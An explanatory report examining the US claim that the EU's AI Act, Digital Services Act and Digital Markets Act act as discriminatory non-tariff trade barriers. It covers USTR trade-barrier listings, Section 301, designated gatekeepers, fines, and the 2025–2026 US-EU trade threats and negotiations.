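# The claim that EU AI and digital rules are non-tariff trade barriers

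## What does it mean to call the EU's digital rules non-tariff barriers?

A trade dispute between the European Union and the United States centres on three EU laws. The AI Act of 2024 regulates artificial intelligence systems according to the risk they pose. The Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 covers how online platforms handle illegal content, advertising and wider social risks. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) of 2022 sets rules of conduct for the largest platform companies. Since early 2025, the Trump administration and large American technology companies have argued that these laws discriminate against American firms and act as trade barriers. EU officials answer that the laws bind every company doing business in Europe, wherever it has its headquarters.

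A tariff is a tax on imported goods. A non-tariff barrier is any other government measure that makes trade harder or more expensive, whether or not the measure is lawful or justified. In *A view from DC*, a column for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, Zweifel-Keegan (2025) gives quotas, licensing and technical standards as the classic examples, and adds that governments mostly use the term as a pejorative for each other's domestic policies. Almost all barriers to trade in digital services are non-tariff barriers, because nobody collects customs duty when someone in France uses an American search engine.

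Some technical rules do exist to keep imports out, so the journalist David Dayen goes too far when he dismisses "non-tariff barrier" as "kind of a made-up term" for laws that businesses would prefer not to follow. But the definition is so wide that calling a law a non-tariff barrier establishes very little about it.

### Three claims in one phrase

Suppose a country requires every child's car seat to survive a side-impact crash test. A foreign manufacturer that never had to run the test at home must now pay a laboratory and perhaps redesign the seat. The rule is a non-tariff barrier because it raises that manufacturer's costs. But domestic manufacturers pay for the same test, and the test keeps children alive, so the added expense is the foreign firm's only grievance.

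If only imported seats needed the test, the rule would discriminate in law, because its wording would treat foreign firms worse. Discrimination in effect is harder to spot. For example, the government might require the test only for seats wider than 45 centimetres, when every imported seat measures 46 and every domestic one measures 44. The wording is neutral, but foreign firms carry the whole burden. Whether this is discrimination depends on whether the narrow seats are comparable. If they are just as dangerous, the cutoff protects local firms. But if wide seats fail more often in crashes, foreign firms carry the burden because they make the riskier product. World Trade Organization (WTO) law covers both forms. In sectors that a member has agreed to open, the WTO's services agreement prohibits even identical treatment if it tilts competition towards domestic suppliers of a like service.

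People who call the EU's digital laws trade barriers can mean that the laws raise costs for American firms (the cost claim), that they treat those firms worse than comparable rivals (the discrimination claim), or that they lack a legitimate purpose (the purpose claim). The International Center for Law & Economics, an American research centre, made the cost claim in a submission to the US government, estimating that the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the AI Act and the EU's data protection regulation each impose direct compliance costs of more than $100 million a year. Heiber (2025), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, made the discrimination claim, calling the DMA's size thresholds "de facto discrimination". The industry group NetChoice came close to the purpose claim in *Trump's USTR Puts America First* (2025), which describes foreign regulations as designed "to handicap U.S. competitiveness".

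Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. A company could spend $100 million on compliance while its European rivals face the same duties, and the money could buy something Europeans want, as it did with the crash test. A rule can also discriminate while serving a good purpose, or burden everyone equally while serving no purpose. Some of the EU's sharpest critics accept the distinction. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that favours retaliation, accepts that regulation is legitimate when it is neutral, proportionate and based on evidence, but argues that it becomes a trade problem when it works as a tool of discrimination (ITIF 2026).

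Whether EU digital rules raise companies' costs depends on what the rules are compared with. The German Marshall Fund's *The EU's Digital Markets Act and Digital Services Act* traces both laws to a strategy of building one digital market out of 27 national ones. Complying with one EU rulebook may cost a company less than complying with 27 national ones, and a gross figure for compliance costs leaves out any such saving.

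### What the laws require

The DMA applies to companies that run a "core platform service", such as a search engine, app store, social network, operating system or browser. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, designates such a company as a gatekeeper if its platform is large and entrenched. The law presumes this when the company meets all of the following tests:

- €7.5 billion in yearly EU turnover, or a market value of €75 billion
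- 45 million monthly end users in the EU
- 10,000 yearly business users in the EU

The company must also offer the service in at least three member states and have kept up its user numbers for three years. It can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate a smaller company after a market investigation.

Under the DMA, a gatekeeper may not rank its own products above those of rivals, or combine a person's data across its services without consent. It must let app developers tell customers about cheaper offers elsewhere, and it must open parts of its operating system to competitors. The maximum fine is 10% of worldwide yearly turnover, or 20% for a repeated infringement. The National Foreign Trade Council, an American business group, describes the duties as including forced data sharing, forced promotion of rival products and a ban on competing in adjacent markets (NFTC 2025).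 The last item overstates the law, because a gatekeeper may enter its business customers' markets but may not use their non-public data to compete against them.

The DSA also applies to much smaller companies, with duties that grow with size. Hosting services of every size must give users a way to report illegal content and must explain why when they remove a post. The DSA leaves the definition of illegal content to other EU laws and the laws of the member states. The heaviest duties fall on very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, roughly a tenth of the population. They must assess each year how their services contribute to systemic risks, such as harm to minors or to elections, then reduce those risks, pay for an independent audit and give vetted researchers access to data. The Commission can fine them up to 6% of worldwide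 yearly turnover.

A company's duties under the AI Act depend on what it builds. The act bans a few practices outright, such as social scoring, and sets requirements for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit decisions. It has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those that underlie chatbots. Their makers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Its maker must then also test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million for makers of general-purpose models, and 7% or €35 million for banned practices, whichever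 is higher in each case.

None of these thresholds refers to nationality, so the argument that they single out American companies has to be that they discriminate in effect.

People who call the rules trade barriers often also object to digital services taxes and ordinary antitrust fines, neither of which is part of the three laws. Individual countries levy digital services taxes on the revenue of large digital companies. Steptoe's *The EU's Upcoming Tech Sovereignty Regulations Could Further Disrupt US-EU Trade Negotiations* notes that the US government is investigating these taxes separately. Ordinary antitrust fines rest on the EU treaties' much older ban on abusing a dominant market position. Under that ban, the Commission has to prove dominance and abuse case by case, whereas a DMA gatekeeper has a fixed list of duties from the start.

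EU digital rules were already being grouped with taxes and fines in February 2025, when Trump signed a memorandum ordering an inquiry into foreign digital taxes, fines, practices and policies together, and the accompanying fact sheet added the DMA and DSA, according to Skadden's *Trump Revives and Expands the Battle Over Digital Services Taxes* (2025). This grouping also affects the figures cited. ITIF's *Defending American Tech in Global Markets* (2025) opens with $6.7 billion in EU fines on American technology companies in 2024. None of those fines can have come from the DMA, DSA or AI Act, because the Commission issued its first DMA fines in April 2025 and its first DSA fine that December, and the AI Act's penalties did not apply until August 2025.

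### How a complaint reaches the official list

The US Trade Representative (USTR), the office that negotiates trade agreements and investigates foreign trade practices, publishes a yearly list of foreign trade barriers called the National Trade Estimate. It invites the public to submit complaints, as in its *Request for Comments on Significant Foreign Trade Barriers* (2025), and companies and trade groups respond. USTR (2026) says it combines these comments with information from other agencies and American embassies before the report goes to the president and Congress by 31 March. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2025), a trade group for technology firms, said in its own submission that such filings are one of the main bases for the list.

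What belongs on the list is disputed. The Trade Act of 1974 tells USTR to identify foreign practices that are "significant barriers to, or distortions of" American exports, investment and electronic commerce. The Biden administration cut the list back in 2024, arguing that governments have a sovereign right to regulate in the public interest. William Reinsch, a trade specialist who was working in Congress when the act passed, objected in CSIS's *Moving from Missed Opportunities to Actual Harm* that any rule hurting American exporters belongs on the list, even if it is legitimate and good for the country that made it. Public Citizen's *Comments to USTR on the National Trade Estimate Report* urged the office to list only trade policies, such as tariffs, quotas and import licensing.

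Reinsch has the better reading of the statute, which contains no test of purpose. For the same reason, a law's appearance on the list is no evidence that the law lacks a legitimate purpose. USTR doesn't have to find discrimination either. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Impact of Reciprocal Trade Agreements Examined in Annual Trade Barrier Report*, the 2026 edition defines barriers as measures that "distort or undermine fair competition", which sounds like more than a claim about cost. But entries come from a process of collecting complaints, in which nobody has to compare the American firm with a European rival.

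American complaints about EU internet rules also predate the second Trump administration. CCIA's *New USTR NTE Report Focuses On Digital Trade Barriers* (2017) welcomed USTR's warnings about EU plans on copyright, online privacy and the "right to be forgotten". Project DISCO's *USTR Documents Digital Trade Barriers in Key Foreign Markets* summarised what appears to be the 2023 edition of the NTE report, published under Biden, in which USTR cited the DMA for at least the second time. When USTR cut back the report in 2024, CCIA protested that it had dropped or scaled back entries on the DMA and the AI Act, among others, and the software industry's association, SIIA (2024), called the omission of the DMA inexcusable.

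The 2025 edition restored them. Zweifel-Keegan reports that it covered the DSA, the DMA, the AI Act and the EU's Data Act. According to NetChoice's summary, USTR listed the DMA as a major barrier and drew attention to the American firms among the gatekeepers, noted that DSA enforcement had intensified, and presented the AI Act as a new compliance burden. Public Citizen quotes the edition as calling the policies it lists "unclear", "potentially restrictive" and "burdensome", terms that mostly express the cost claim.

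*Trump's Updated "Special Book"* (St. Louis, 2026) reports that in the 2026 edition USTR again listed the AI Act, now alongside AI policies in five other jurisdictions, and that it listed digital competition laws in nine jurisdictions as barriers, including the EU's DMA. St. Louis, who directs Public Citizen's trade programme, does not mention the DSA. CCIA (2026) welcomed the edition for its attention to "asymmetric platform regulation", the trade group's usual label for laws like the DMA.

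In October 2026 CCIA sent USTR a list of 778 barriers in 76 countries for the agency's next annual report, up from 516 in 61 countries a year earlier, according to *CCIA Submits List of Digital Trade Barriers for USTR's Annual Report* (Jones, 2026). Part of the increase comes from three new categories, including one for satellites and submarine cables. In the announcement, CCIA complains of discriminatory platform rules, digital services taxes, obstacles to AI development and copyright changes that constrain AI training, and it asks for "sustained engagement" with trading partners. The announcement names no EU law, but CCIA's *2025 Digital Trade Barriers in the EU* (2025) listed 67 barriers and described the DMA's obligations as overwhelmingly aimed at American companies.

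Public Citizen has tried to measure the demand from the other side. Its researchers read the comments that 12 technology-aligned trade groups had filed for the 2026 edition and found objections to the laws of 64 countries, Dayen reports. Public Citizen's *Map* of these requests covers hundreds of digital rules, up from the more than 100 policies in over 45 jurisdictions that the group had documented before. After USTR published the 2026 edition, a second Public Citizen *Map* counted digital policies under attack in 76 countries, against 65 the year before, and matched them with the groups that had complained. (The edition itself has entries for 63 markets, so Public Citizen is presumably counting the members of blocs separately.)

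USTR compiles its report from company complaints, so the two would overlap under any administration. Public Citizen takes this overlap as proof that industry sets the agenda, but the 2024 edition is better evidence, and it shows that the administration in office decides what to list. Industry wanted the DMA listed that year too, and USTR left it out.

### Section 301

Being on the list carries no penalty. To impose one, the US government needs a separate legal power, and critics of the DMA most often propose Section 301 of the Trade Act. USTR can open an investigation by itself or on a company's petition. It must consult the foreign government and hear public comment, and it usually has twelve months to decide. To act, it must find that the foreign practice burdens or restricts American commerce, and that it violates a trade agreement or other international rights of the United States, is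 discriminatory, or is "unreasonable". The statute defines "unreasonable" to include practices that are unfair and inequitable even if they violate no such right. USTR could therefore act against the DMA without proving discrimination, if it could explain why the law was unfair.

If USTR makes such a finding, it can impose tariffs, charge fees on foreign services or restrict them, suspend trade concessions, or negotiate an agreement to end the practice. MacRumors' *Trump Administration Threatens Retaliation Over EU's DMA and DSA Enforcement* (2025) reproduces a USTR statement that cited the power to charge fees on foreign services or restrict them. The penalty can also fall on industries outside the dispute. In 2019, after investigating France's digital services tax, USTR proposed tariffs on sparkling wine and handbags. ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory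 EU Policies* (2026) recommends an investigation of the DMA as a fallback if talks between Washington and the Commission fail.

A single American office investigates the foreign law, judges it and chooses the penalty. The EU could challenge the resulting tariffs at the WTO, but winning might change little. In 2020 a WTO panel ruled that American Section 301 tariffs on China broke its rules, but the United States kept the tariffs.

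## Do the rules discriminate against American companies?

Most of the argument over discrimination concerns the DMA. Even ITIF, whose June 2026 report argues for retaliation, accepts that the DMA's wording is neutral. The dispute is over the law's effect on American companies and whether European lawmakers intended that effect.

ITIF has published the fullest version of the case, and some of its funders have a stake in the outcome. Its public list of supporters has included Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, which are all gatekeepers.

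### The case against the DMA

According to ITIF, American companies own nearly all the services that the DMA covers, and some of the law's framers said publicly which companies they had in mind. ITIF also says that European companies with strong market positions escape the law, while most of the money from EU technology fines comes from American firms. Its *EU Regulatory Actions Against US Tech Companies*, published in April 2025, concludes that the EU runs a "de facto tariff system". ITIF finds it unbelievable that the EU would have passed a law that fell on five European firms and one American one.

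USTR likewise said in its 2025 list of trade barriers that the DMA raises costs for American firms "while not placing a similar burden on EU competitors". Portuese (2025) quotes this passage in *Written Testimony of Professor Aurelien Portuese*, for a congressional hearing that December.

At the same hearing, Auer (2025), who directs competition policy at the International Center for Law & Economics, suggested in *Written Testimony of Dirk Auer* that European politicians have less reason to protect American tech companies because they employ few Europeans. Apple employs about 22,000 people in Europe and Meta about 19,000, whereas the car industry supports 13.8 million jobs. Farmers can block motorways, he said, but nobody protests in Brussels when the Commission fines Google. France and Germany demanded new merger rules within a month of the Commission blocking a merger between the train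 makers Siemens and Alstom. Auer calls the EU's regime "protectionist in effect, if not in express intent".

Auer's theory explains why a law like the DMA was easy to pass better than it explains enforcement. The Commission blocked the Siemens merger, and in 2016 and 2017 it fined European truck makers about €3.8 billion for running a cartel.

### Which companies the laws cover

The table groups designated companies and services by their owner's home country. The DMA column uses the seven gatekeepers in ITIF's June 2026 report, and the DSA column uses the Commission's list as of February 2026.

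| Owner's home | DMA gatekeepers | Very large platforms and search engines (DSA) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 6: Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Booking, Meta, Microsoft | 17, including Amazon, Booking.com, Facebook, Google Search, Wikipedia and X |
| China | 1: ByteDance | 4: AliExpress, Shein, Temu, TikTok |
| European Union | 0 | 3: Zalando, XNXX, XVideos |
| Canada | 0 | 1: Pornhub |

(Shein began in China and now has its headquarters in Singapore.)

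ITIF counts five of the seven gatekeepers as American, and 21 of the gatekeepers' 23 designated services, because it treats Booking.com as European. Booking.com operates from Amsterdam, but its parent company is in Connecticut. Counting by ownership gives six of seven gatekeepers and 22 of 23 services, so ITIF understates its own case. Portuese goes too far in saying that every gatekeeper is now American, including TikTok. The TikTok sale covered the American business, and ByteDance kept the European one.

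The evidence on the DSA is more mixed. About two thirds of the designated services have American owners, but the four Chinese ones are very large, and AliExpress alone has 193 million EU users, according to the South China Morning Post's *EU fines AliExpress US$630 million over illegal products* (2026). The German fashion retailer Zalando sued the Commission over its designation and lost in September 2025.

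### What the framers said

The main evidence of intent to discriminate comes from Andreas Schwab, the German politician who steered the DMA through the European Parliament. ITIF quotes him as wanting to focus on "the top five" companies and not to add a European one just to "appease the U.S." Portuese quotes him at greater length, from June 2021, as wanting to start with "the biggest bottlenecks" and go down the list to number five, "and maybe six with [China's] Alibaba", but not to add a seventh "to include a European gatekeeper just to please Biden".

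Schwab plainly knew which companies the law would cover, but he was ranking them by size, and a Chinese company came before any European one. He was refusing to add a European firm for appearances, which is different from setting the cutoff to exempt one.

The history of the thresholds is better evidence for ITIF's argument. The Commission first proposed €6.5 billion in turnover or €65 billion in market value. Schwab's committee wanted €8 billion and €80 billion, and the final figures fell in between. Raising the thresholds could only help companies smaller than the very largest, and Europe's companies are in that group. How much it helped them is less clear, since the user tests would probably have excluded most European platforms anyway.

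Portuese also points to European leaders' talk of "digital sovereignty", which he considers a euphemism for protectionism. Sometimes it is, but Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, defined the idea in 2020 as Europe's ability to make its own choices according to its own values and rules, a definition that would fit almost any regulation.

### Why Spotify is not a gatekeeper

ITIF names two European companies, the music service Spotify and the software maker SAP, that it says may hold dominant positions yet escape the DMA because their total revenues or user numbers are too small. For Spotify, this explanation doesn't work:

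- **Money:** Spotify's market value was well above €75 billion for most of 2025, so it passes.
- **Users:** It has more than 700 million monthly users worldwide, over a quarter of them in Europe. It almost certainly passes the test of 45 million in the EU.
- **Type of service:** The DMA lists ten kinds of core platform service, and music streaming is not one of them. Spotify fails here, and its size no longer matters.

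SAP is worth more than Spotify, but it mostly sells software to companies and doesn't stand between them and tens of millions of consumers.

The EU says it chose those ten categories because other businesses depend on these services to reach their customers. For example, Apple can forbid Spotify's app to mention a cheaper price, and Spotify has no such power over Apple. Musicians arguably depend on Spotify much as developers depend on Apple, so a category for streaming would have been defensible. But its absence also benefits Netflix, and American business software companies such as Salesforce are outside the law for the same reason as SAP.

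ITIF has a stronger example in the European firms that lead their national markets. Allegro, for instance, is a much bigger online marketplace in Poland than Amazon is. The DMA's duties apply to Amazon there but not to Allegro, because the thresholds measure size across the EU rather than dominance in one country. ITIF prefers the British approach, under which the regulator must first show that a company has "substantial and entrenched market power". That test could cover a company like Allegro. But ITIF's list of British designations so far contains only Apple and Google, so a test of market power can also result in only American companies being designated.

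### Who pays the fines

These are the main fines that EU and national regulators imposed on large technology companies in 2025 and 2026:

| Date | Company | Law | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Apple (US) | DMA | €500 million |
| April 2025 | Meta (US) | DMA | €200 million |
| May 2025 | TikTok (China) | Data protection | €530 million |
| September 2025 | Google (US) | Ordinary antitrust (advertising) | €2.95 billion |
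| December 2025 | X (US) | DSA | €120 million |
| May 2026 | Temu (China) | DSA | €200 million |
| July 2026 | AliExpress (China) | DSA | €550 million |
| July 2026 | Google (US) | DMA | €890 million |

The last of these is the largest total for any company under the DMA, according to Xinhua's *EU fines Google 890 mln euros over search bias, Play Store restrictions* (2026). The European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026) describes the two decisions that make up the total. One fined Google €460 million for ranking its own services, which Xinhua says include shopping, hotels, transport and sports, above those of rivals in search results. The other fined it €430 million for stopping app developers from pointing users to cheaper offers outside Google's app store. The Commission gave Google 60 days to end both practices or risk daily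 penalties.

The Commission also credited Google with "substantial progress towards compliance" for display changes it had begun to test, according to Tech Policy Press' *The High Stakes Behind the EU's €890M Google DMA Fine*. The Commission and Google are still discussing how the decision applies to Google's AI-generated answers.

American companies account for 78% of the money in the table, and Google alone for 65%. These shares by themselves are little evidence of bias. Suppose a law covers ten companies, nine of them American, and all ten are equally likely to break it. A regulator that ignored nationality would still collect about nine tenths of its fines from the American companies. It would collect even more from them if they were bigger than the tenth, because the maximum fine rises with worldwide turnover. Testing for bias requires comparing the American share of fines with the American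 share of covered business and of violations.

American firms own 22 of the 23 services covered by the DMA and have paid all the fines. An unbiased regulator would produce roughly the same result, so the fines add no evidence of discrimination beyond the complaint about which services are covered. If shares of fines were evidence of bias, they would suggest that the DSA discriminates against Chinese firms, which own 16% of the listed services and have paid 86% of the fines in the table. American firms own 68% of the services and have paid 14%.

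Three DSA fines are too few to show whether the rules discriminate against American companies, and the balance could change quickly. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (3 December 2026), the European Commission accuses Meta of failing to protect users from scam advertisements. A €1 billion fine in that case would make American firms the main payers, even if the Commission's treatment of them had not changed.

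To judge whether the rules discriminate, it helps to look at what the companies did. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that the Commission fined X partly because its blue checkmarks could mislead users and expose them to scams. ABC News (2026), in *EU hits AliExpress with record 550M-euro fine*, reports that AliExpress had failed to curb sales of counterfeit and unsafe products. *EU Gives Temu Four Months to Carry Out Digital Services Act Plan* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Temu had not properly assessed how illegal products on its site could harm consumers. X is asking the EU's General Court to annul its fine, and Apple and Meta have appealed against theirs.

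EU judges sometimes side with the companies. In 2024 the General Court annulled a €1.49 billion fine on Google, although the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Google Android* (2026) upheld a separate fine of about €4.1 billion for abuse of a dominant position. ITIF seems to include the annulled fine when it puts Google's antitrust fines at over €11 billion. Security Affairs' *Google Fined €890M Under EU Digital Markets Act* gives a lower total of €10.38 billion, even though it includes the July 2026 fines.

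Some critics see fines as a source of income. ITIF calculates that the fines on American technology firms in 2024 equalled almost a fifth of the EU's tariff revenue, and Auer notes that antitrust fines reduce what member states pay into the EU budget. The incentive exists, but the comparison with tariff revenue makes the fines look large because that revenue is small. The Google fine of July 2026 comes to less than half a percent of one year's EU budget, and data protection fines go to national treasuries.

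The claim that the DSA discriminates is weak on this evidence. European and Chinese platforms have the same duties as American platforms of the same size, and Chinese ones have received the largest fines. Much of the American anger at the DSA is about free speech, which is a complaint about the law's purpose rather than about discrimination.

### The trade-law test

The DMA is harder to judge. A WTO panel would first ask whether the EU had promised to open the sector concerned. The EU made most of its promises in the 1990s, and lawyers could dispute whether they cover app stores or social networks. If they do, the panel would ask whether the companies are comparable and whether the DMA puts the American ones at a disadvantage. These questions also matter under US law, because Section 301 counts a denial of equal treatment as discriminatory.

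WTO judges decide whether companies are comparable mainly by looking at whether they compete for the same customers. In a 1997 case about bananas, the appeal judges refused to make a measure's aim part of the test for services. This helps the American side, which would not need Schwab's quotations. The EU could argue that its rules serve a good purpose only later, under a limited list of exceptions.

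Amazon and Allegro compete for the same Polish shoppers and merchants. The DMA restricts how Amazon uses merchants' data and ranks its own products, but it doesn't restrict Allegro. Allegro is still subject to ordinary competition law, and Poland's regulator fined it in 2022 for favouring its own shop, which Allegro appealed. A panel could reasonably find that the DMA favours the European company in this market.

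The EU's best reply comes from a 2005 dispute about cigarettes. The Dominican Republic required every cigarette seller, foreign or domestic, to post a bond of the same size. Honduras complained that the bond cost its importer more per packet, because the importer sold fewer packets. The appeal judges rejected the complaint because the disadvantage came from the importer's market share, not from where the cigarettes were made. The EU could likewise argue that Amazon's burden comes from its size, not its nationality, and point out that eBay, an American competitor in Europe, is not a gatekeeper. But the cigarette case was about goods, and later rulings have read it narrowly.

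The size of the disadvantage is also disputed. Portuese reports that the Commission expected compliance to cost gatekeepers about €10 million to €21 million a year. ITIF cites an industry estimate of about $200 million for each American gatekeeper, and says that Meta had spent 590,000 working hours on compliance by March 2024. Those figures are plausible. ITIF also repeats an estimate that the DMA could reduce the five companies' revenue by $500 billion to $800 billion in 2030, which is hard to believe, as their worldwide revenue in 2025 was about $2 trillion.

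Some American companies also gain from the DMA. The game maker Epic and the review site Yelp have pressed the EU to act against larger American rivals, and travel sites such as Expedia benefit if Google stops favouring its own hotel listings. ITIF answers that such companies use EU regulation "to do their dirty work for them", and that their complaints don't make the law neutral. A rule can indeed help some American firms and still discriminate against others. But these examples suggest that the main conflict is between large platforms and the businesses that depend on them, whether American or European.

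US authorities have accused the same companies of monopolisation, suing Microsoft in 1998, Google and Meta in 2020, Amazon in 2023 and Apple in 2024. Meta won at trial. Google lost two cases. In one of them, an American court found that it had an illegal monopoly in advertising technology, five months before the Commission imposed the €2.95 billion fine. Portuese, who wants Congress to act against the DMA, concedes that the law's app store rules largely match what American courts ordered after Epic sued Apple and Google.

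He answers that courts can secure those benefits case by case, without the DMA's drawbacks. This argument is mostly about method, but part of it bears on discrimination. In an ordinary antitrust case, a company can argue that its conduct helps consumers. The DMA largely removes that defence for gatekeepers but not for their smaller European rivals.

The claim that the DMA discriminates in effect is strongest in markets where a gatekeeper competes with a European market leader, as in Polish online retail. It is weak for phone operating systems and internet search, where the law has almost no comparable European company to favour. The DMA's most disputed duties apply largely to those two markets.

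### The AI Act

There is little evidence for Auer's view that the AI Act, like the other two laws, is industrial policy "designed to handicap foreign incumbents". Any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU has the same basic duties, whether it is American like OpenAI, French like Mistral, or Chinese like DeepSeek and Alibaba. By outside estimates, a model that Mistral released in 2024 passed the computing threshold for the extra duties on models with systemic risk.

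The act may burden Mistral more than its American competitors, because they can delay a product in Europe and sell it elsewhere first, while Europe is Mistral's home market. In July 2025 Mistral joined Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and dozens of other European companies in asking the Commission to postpone the act's main duties for two years.

American critics mostly object to the burden of the rules and the reach of EU law, rather than to discrimination. Developers worry that the required summary of training data will expose trade secrets. They also dislike the EU's view that a model sold in Europe must respect European copyright rules wherever it was trained. The copyright rule exists partly to stop foreign developers from gaining an advantage over European ones by training under looser laws. Meta refused to sign the Code of Practice, the voluntary guide to complying with the model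 rules, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act.

ITIF argues that the compliance burden falls most heavily on the largest companies, which are mainly American. That is probably true of the systemic-risk duties, since American firms train most of the largest models. But Mistral and the Chinese developers take on the same duties once they train at that scale, so of the three laws, the AI Act gives the least support to a claim of discrimination. Enforcement could still change that, but the Commission gained the power to fine makers of general-purpose models only in August 2026, and no fine under the AI Act was publicly known by early December.

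## How has the claim been used in trade threats, and how has the EU answered?

The Trump administration has used the claim mainly as a bargaining tool. Between February 2025 and October 2026, it repeatedly told the EU to soften its digital rules or face tariffs and other penalties, but by early November 2026 it had not opened a formal trade case against any of the three laws. The EU has kept offering to talk while refusing to include changes to the laws in a trade deal.

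These were the main American threats and demands:

| Date | Threat or demand | Aimed at |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Tariffs | Digital services taxes, fines, DMA, DSA |
| August 2025 | Tariffs and limits on chip exports | Digital taxes, DMA, DSA |
| September 2025 | Section 301 case | Google's antitrust fine |
| November 2025 | No cut in steel tariffs | DMA and digital rules in general |
| December 2025 | Fees or limits on European service companies | Lawsuits, taxes, fines and directives |
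| June 2026 | 100% tariffs | New digital services taxes |
| July 2026 | Section 301 case and tariffs | Fines on American technology companies |
| October 2026 | No cut in steel tariffs | DMA enforcement |

None of these threats mentioned the AI Act by name, but American officials denounced it along with the DMA and DSA during the 2025 trade talks, according to Euronews (2025). They also pressed the Commission to weaken the Code of Practice, according to Accounting Today's *EU defends digital taxes after Trump calls them unfair on US*.

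### The first threats

In the February memorandum *Defending American Companies and Innovators From Overseas Extortion* (White House, 2025), Trump promised tariffs whenever a foreign government put a burden on American companies that was "discriminatory, disproportionate, or designed to transfer" their money or intellectual property abroad. Under this wording, the EU could face tariffs over a fine that was too large, even if it fined all companies alike. Trump also told USTR to set up a process for companies to report foreign rules that harmed them.

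The accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Issues Directive to Prevent the Unfair Exploitation* (2025), said the DMA and DSA would face "scrutiny". In March, Teresa Ribera, the Commission's competition chief, and Henna Virkkunen, its technology commissioner, answered a similar complaint from an American congressman. They wrote that the DMA does not target American companies.

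In April, Trump's trade adviser Peter Navarro wrote in the Financial Times that foreign countries used non-tariff weapons against American exports. His examples included currency manipulation, dumping and "lawfare" against America's largest technology companies in places like the EU. A few days later, Ursula von der Leyen told the same newspaper that the EU would not negotiate over its digital rules and could tax digital advertising revenue if the trade talks failed.

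The Commission fined Apple and Meta under the DMA later that month, during a 90-day pause in Trump's new tariffs. White House spokesman Brian Hughes said the United States would treat rules that target American companies and "enable censorship" as barriers to trade, according to Axios' *Trump's trade war collides with EU's moves on Big Tech*. The fines concerned app store terms and users' consent to data sharing, not censorship. EU officials denied that the trade talks had influenced their timing.

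### What the Turnberry deal left open

On 27 July 2025, Trump and von der Leyen agreed on a trade deal in Turnberry, Scotland. Covington's *US EU trade framework outcome and next steps* (2026) reports that the United States had planned a 30% tariff on EU goods from 1 August, and that the EU had prepared countermeasures on up to €93 billion of American exports for 7 August. The deal averted both, capping American tariffs on most EU goods at 15% but leaving those on steel and aluminium at 50%.

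The two sides needed almost four more weeks to agree on a written statement. The digital rules caused part of the delay, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Bloomberg's *EU-US Trade Statement Held Up Over Digital Laws, FT Says* (2025). Washington wanted wording that kept open the possibility of concessions on the DSA.

In the final text, the European Commission's *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework* (2025), the US and EU "commit to address unjustified digital trade barriers". They make only two specific promises. The EU will not adopt network usage fees, which telecoms companies would like to collect from large websites, and neither side will put customs duties on electronic transmissions. The DMA, DSA and AI Act do not appear in the text.

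The Commission said it had made "very clear" to the Americans that changes to the DMA and DSA "were not on the table", according to PYMNTS's *EU Tech Regs Remain a Flash Point in US Trade Talks* (2025). The rest of the joint statement supports this account, because it names the laws on which the EU did give ground. For example, the EU promised to address American concerns about its deforestation rules and to propose changes to the liability provisions in its directive on companies' supply chains. The Americans would surely have wanted any similar promise about the DMA in writing too.

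The Commission went further in late August, when a spokesperson said the digital rules had never been part of the discussions, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump squares off with Brussels over its digital rulebook*. That is hard to believe after weeks of argument over the wording. More likely, the Europeans kept refusing American requests.

Both sides could claim success because the statement does not define "unjustified" or provide a procedure for deciding which barriers qualify. GMF's *Trade explainer August 2025* (2025) also notes that the statement is not legally binding. The American technology industry could welcome it as a promise to deal with its complaints, as CCIA (2025) did, while the Commission could say that it had promised nothing about its laws.

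In December the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, said that the deal contained "language about no discrimination against US digital actors", according to Bloomberg's *Greer ‘Disappointed’ in EU Treatment of US Tech After Trade Deal* (2025). The August statement has no such language.

### The August threat and the EU's two replies

Four days after the joint statement, Trump wrote on social media that digital taxes, "Digital Services Legislation" and "Digital Markets Regulations" were designed to harm American technology or discriminate against it. He threatened to impose "substantial additional Tariffs" and restrict exports of American chips unless countries removed these measures. The EU had just said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips.

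The Commission gave two replies, which it has repeated ever since. One is that the rules apply equally. A spokesperson said that the DSA "does not look at the color of a company", or at its owner or home jurisdiction. Trump had also complained that the rules gave China's largest technology companies a complete pass. The Commission pointed out that its last three decisions under the DSA had concerned AliExpress, Temu and TikTok, all Chinese-owned, as PYMNTS reported. (None of the three was a fine.)

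The EU's other reply is that it has a right to regulate. Paula Pinho, the Commission's chief spokesperson, said it was "the sovereign right of the EU and its member states" to regulate economic activity on their territory, according to Euronews (2025). She added that trade and regulation were "separate questions".

Equal application is a good answer to the charge that the laws discriminate in their wording, but a weaker answer to the charge that they discriminate in effect. The Chinese cases support the EU's argument on the DSA but have little bearing on the DMA.

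The EU can cite its right to regulate against the complaint that its rules lack a legitimate purpose. That right doesn't settle either charge of discrimination, because the EU has accepted limits on it in trade agreements. For example, a country that has promised equal treatment may ban dangerous car seats, but it may not ban only the imported ones.

Trump threatened again in September, after the Commission fined Google in an antitrust case. He said he would have to start a Section 301 proceeding to nullify the penalties, but USTR did not open one.

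### Steel in exchange for softer rules

In November 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Greer met in Brussels with EU trade ministers, who wanted relief from the 50% tariff on steel and aluminium. Lutnick said in an interview that if the EU rolled back its technology rules, "we will come up with a cool steel and aluminum deal", according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick Says EU Must Ease Tech Rules for Lower Steel Tariffs* (2025).

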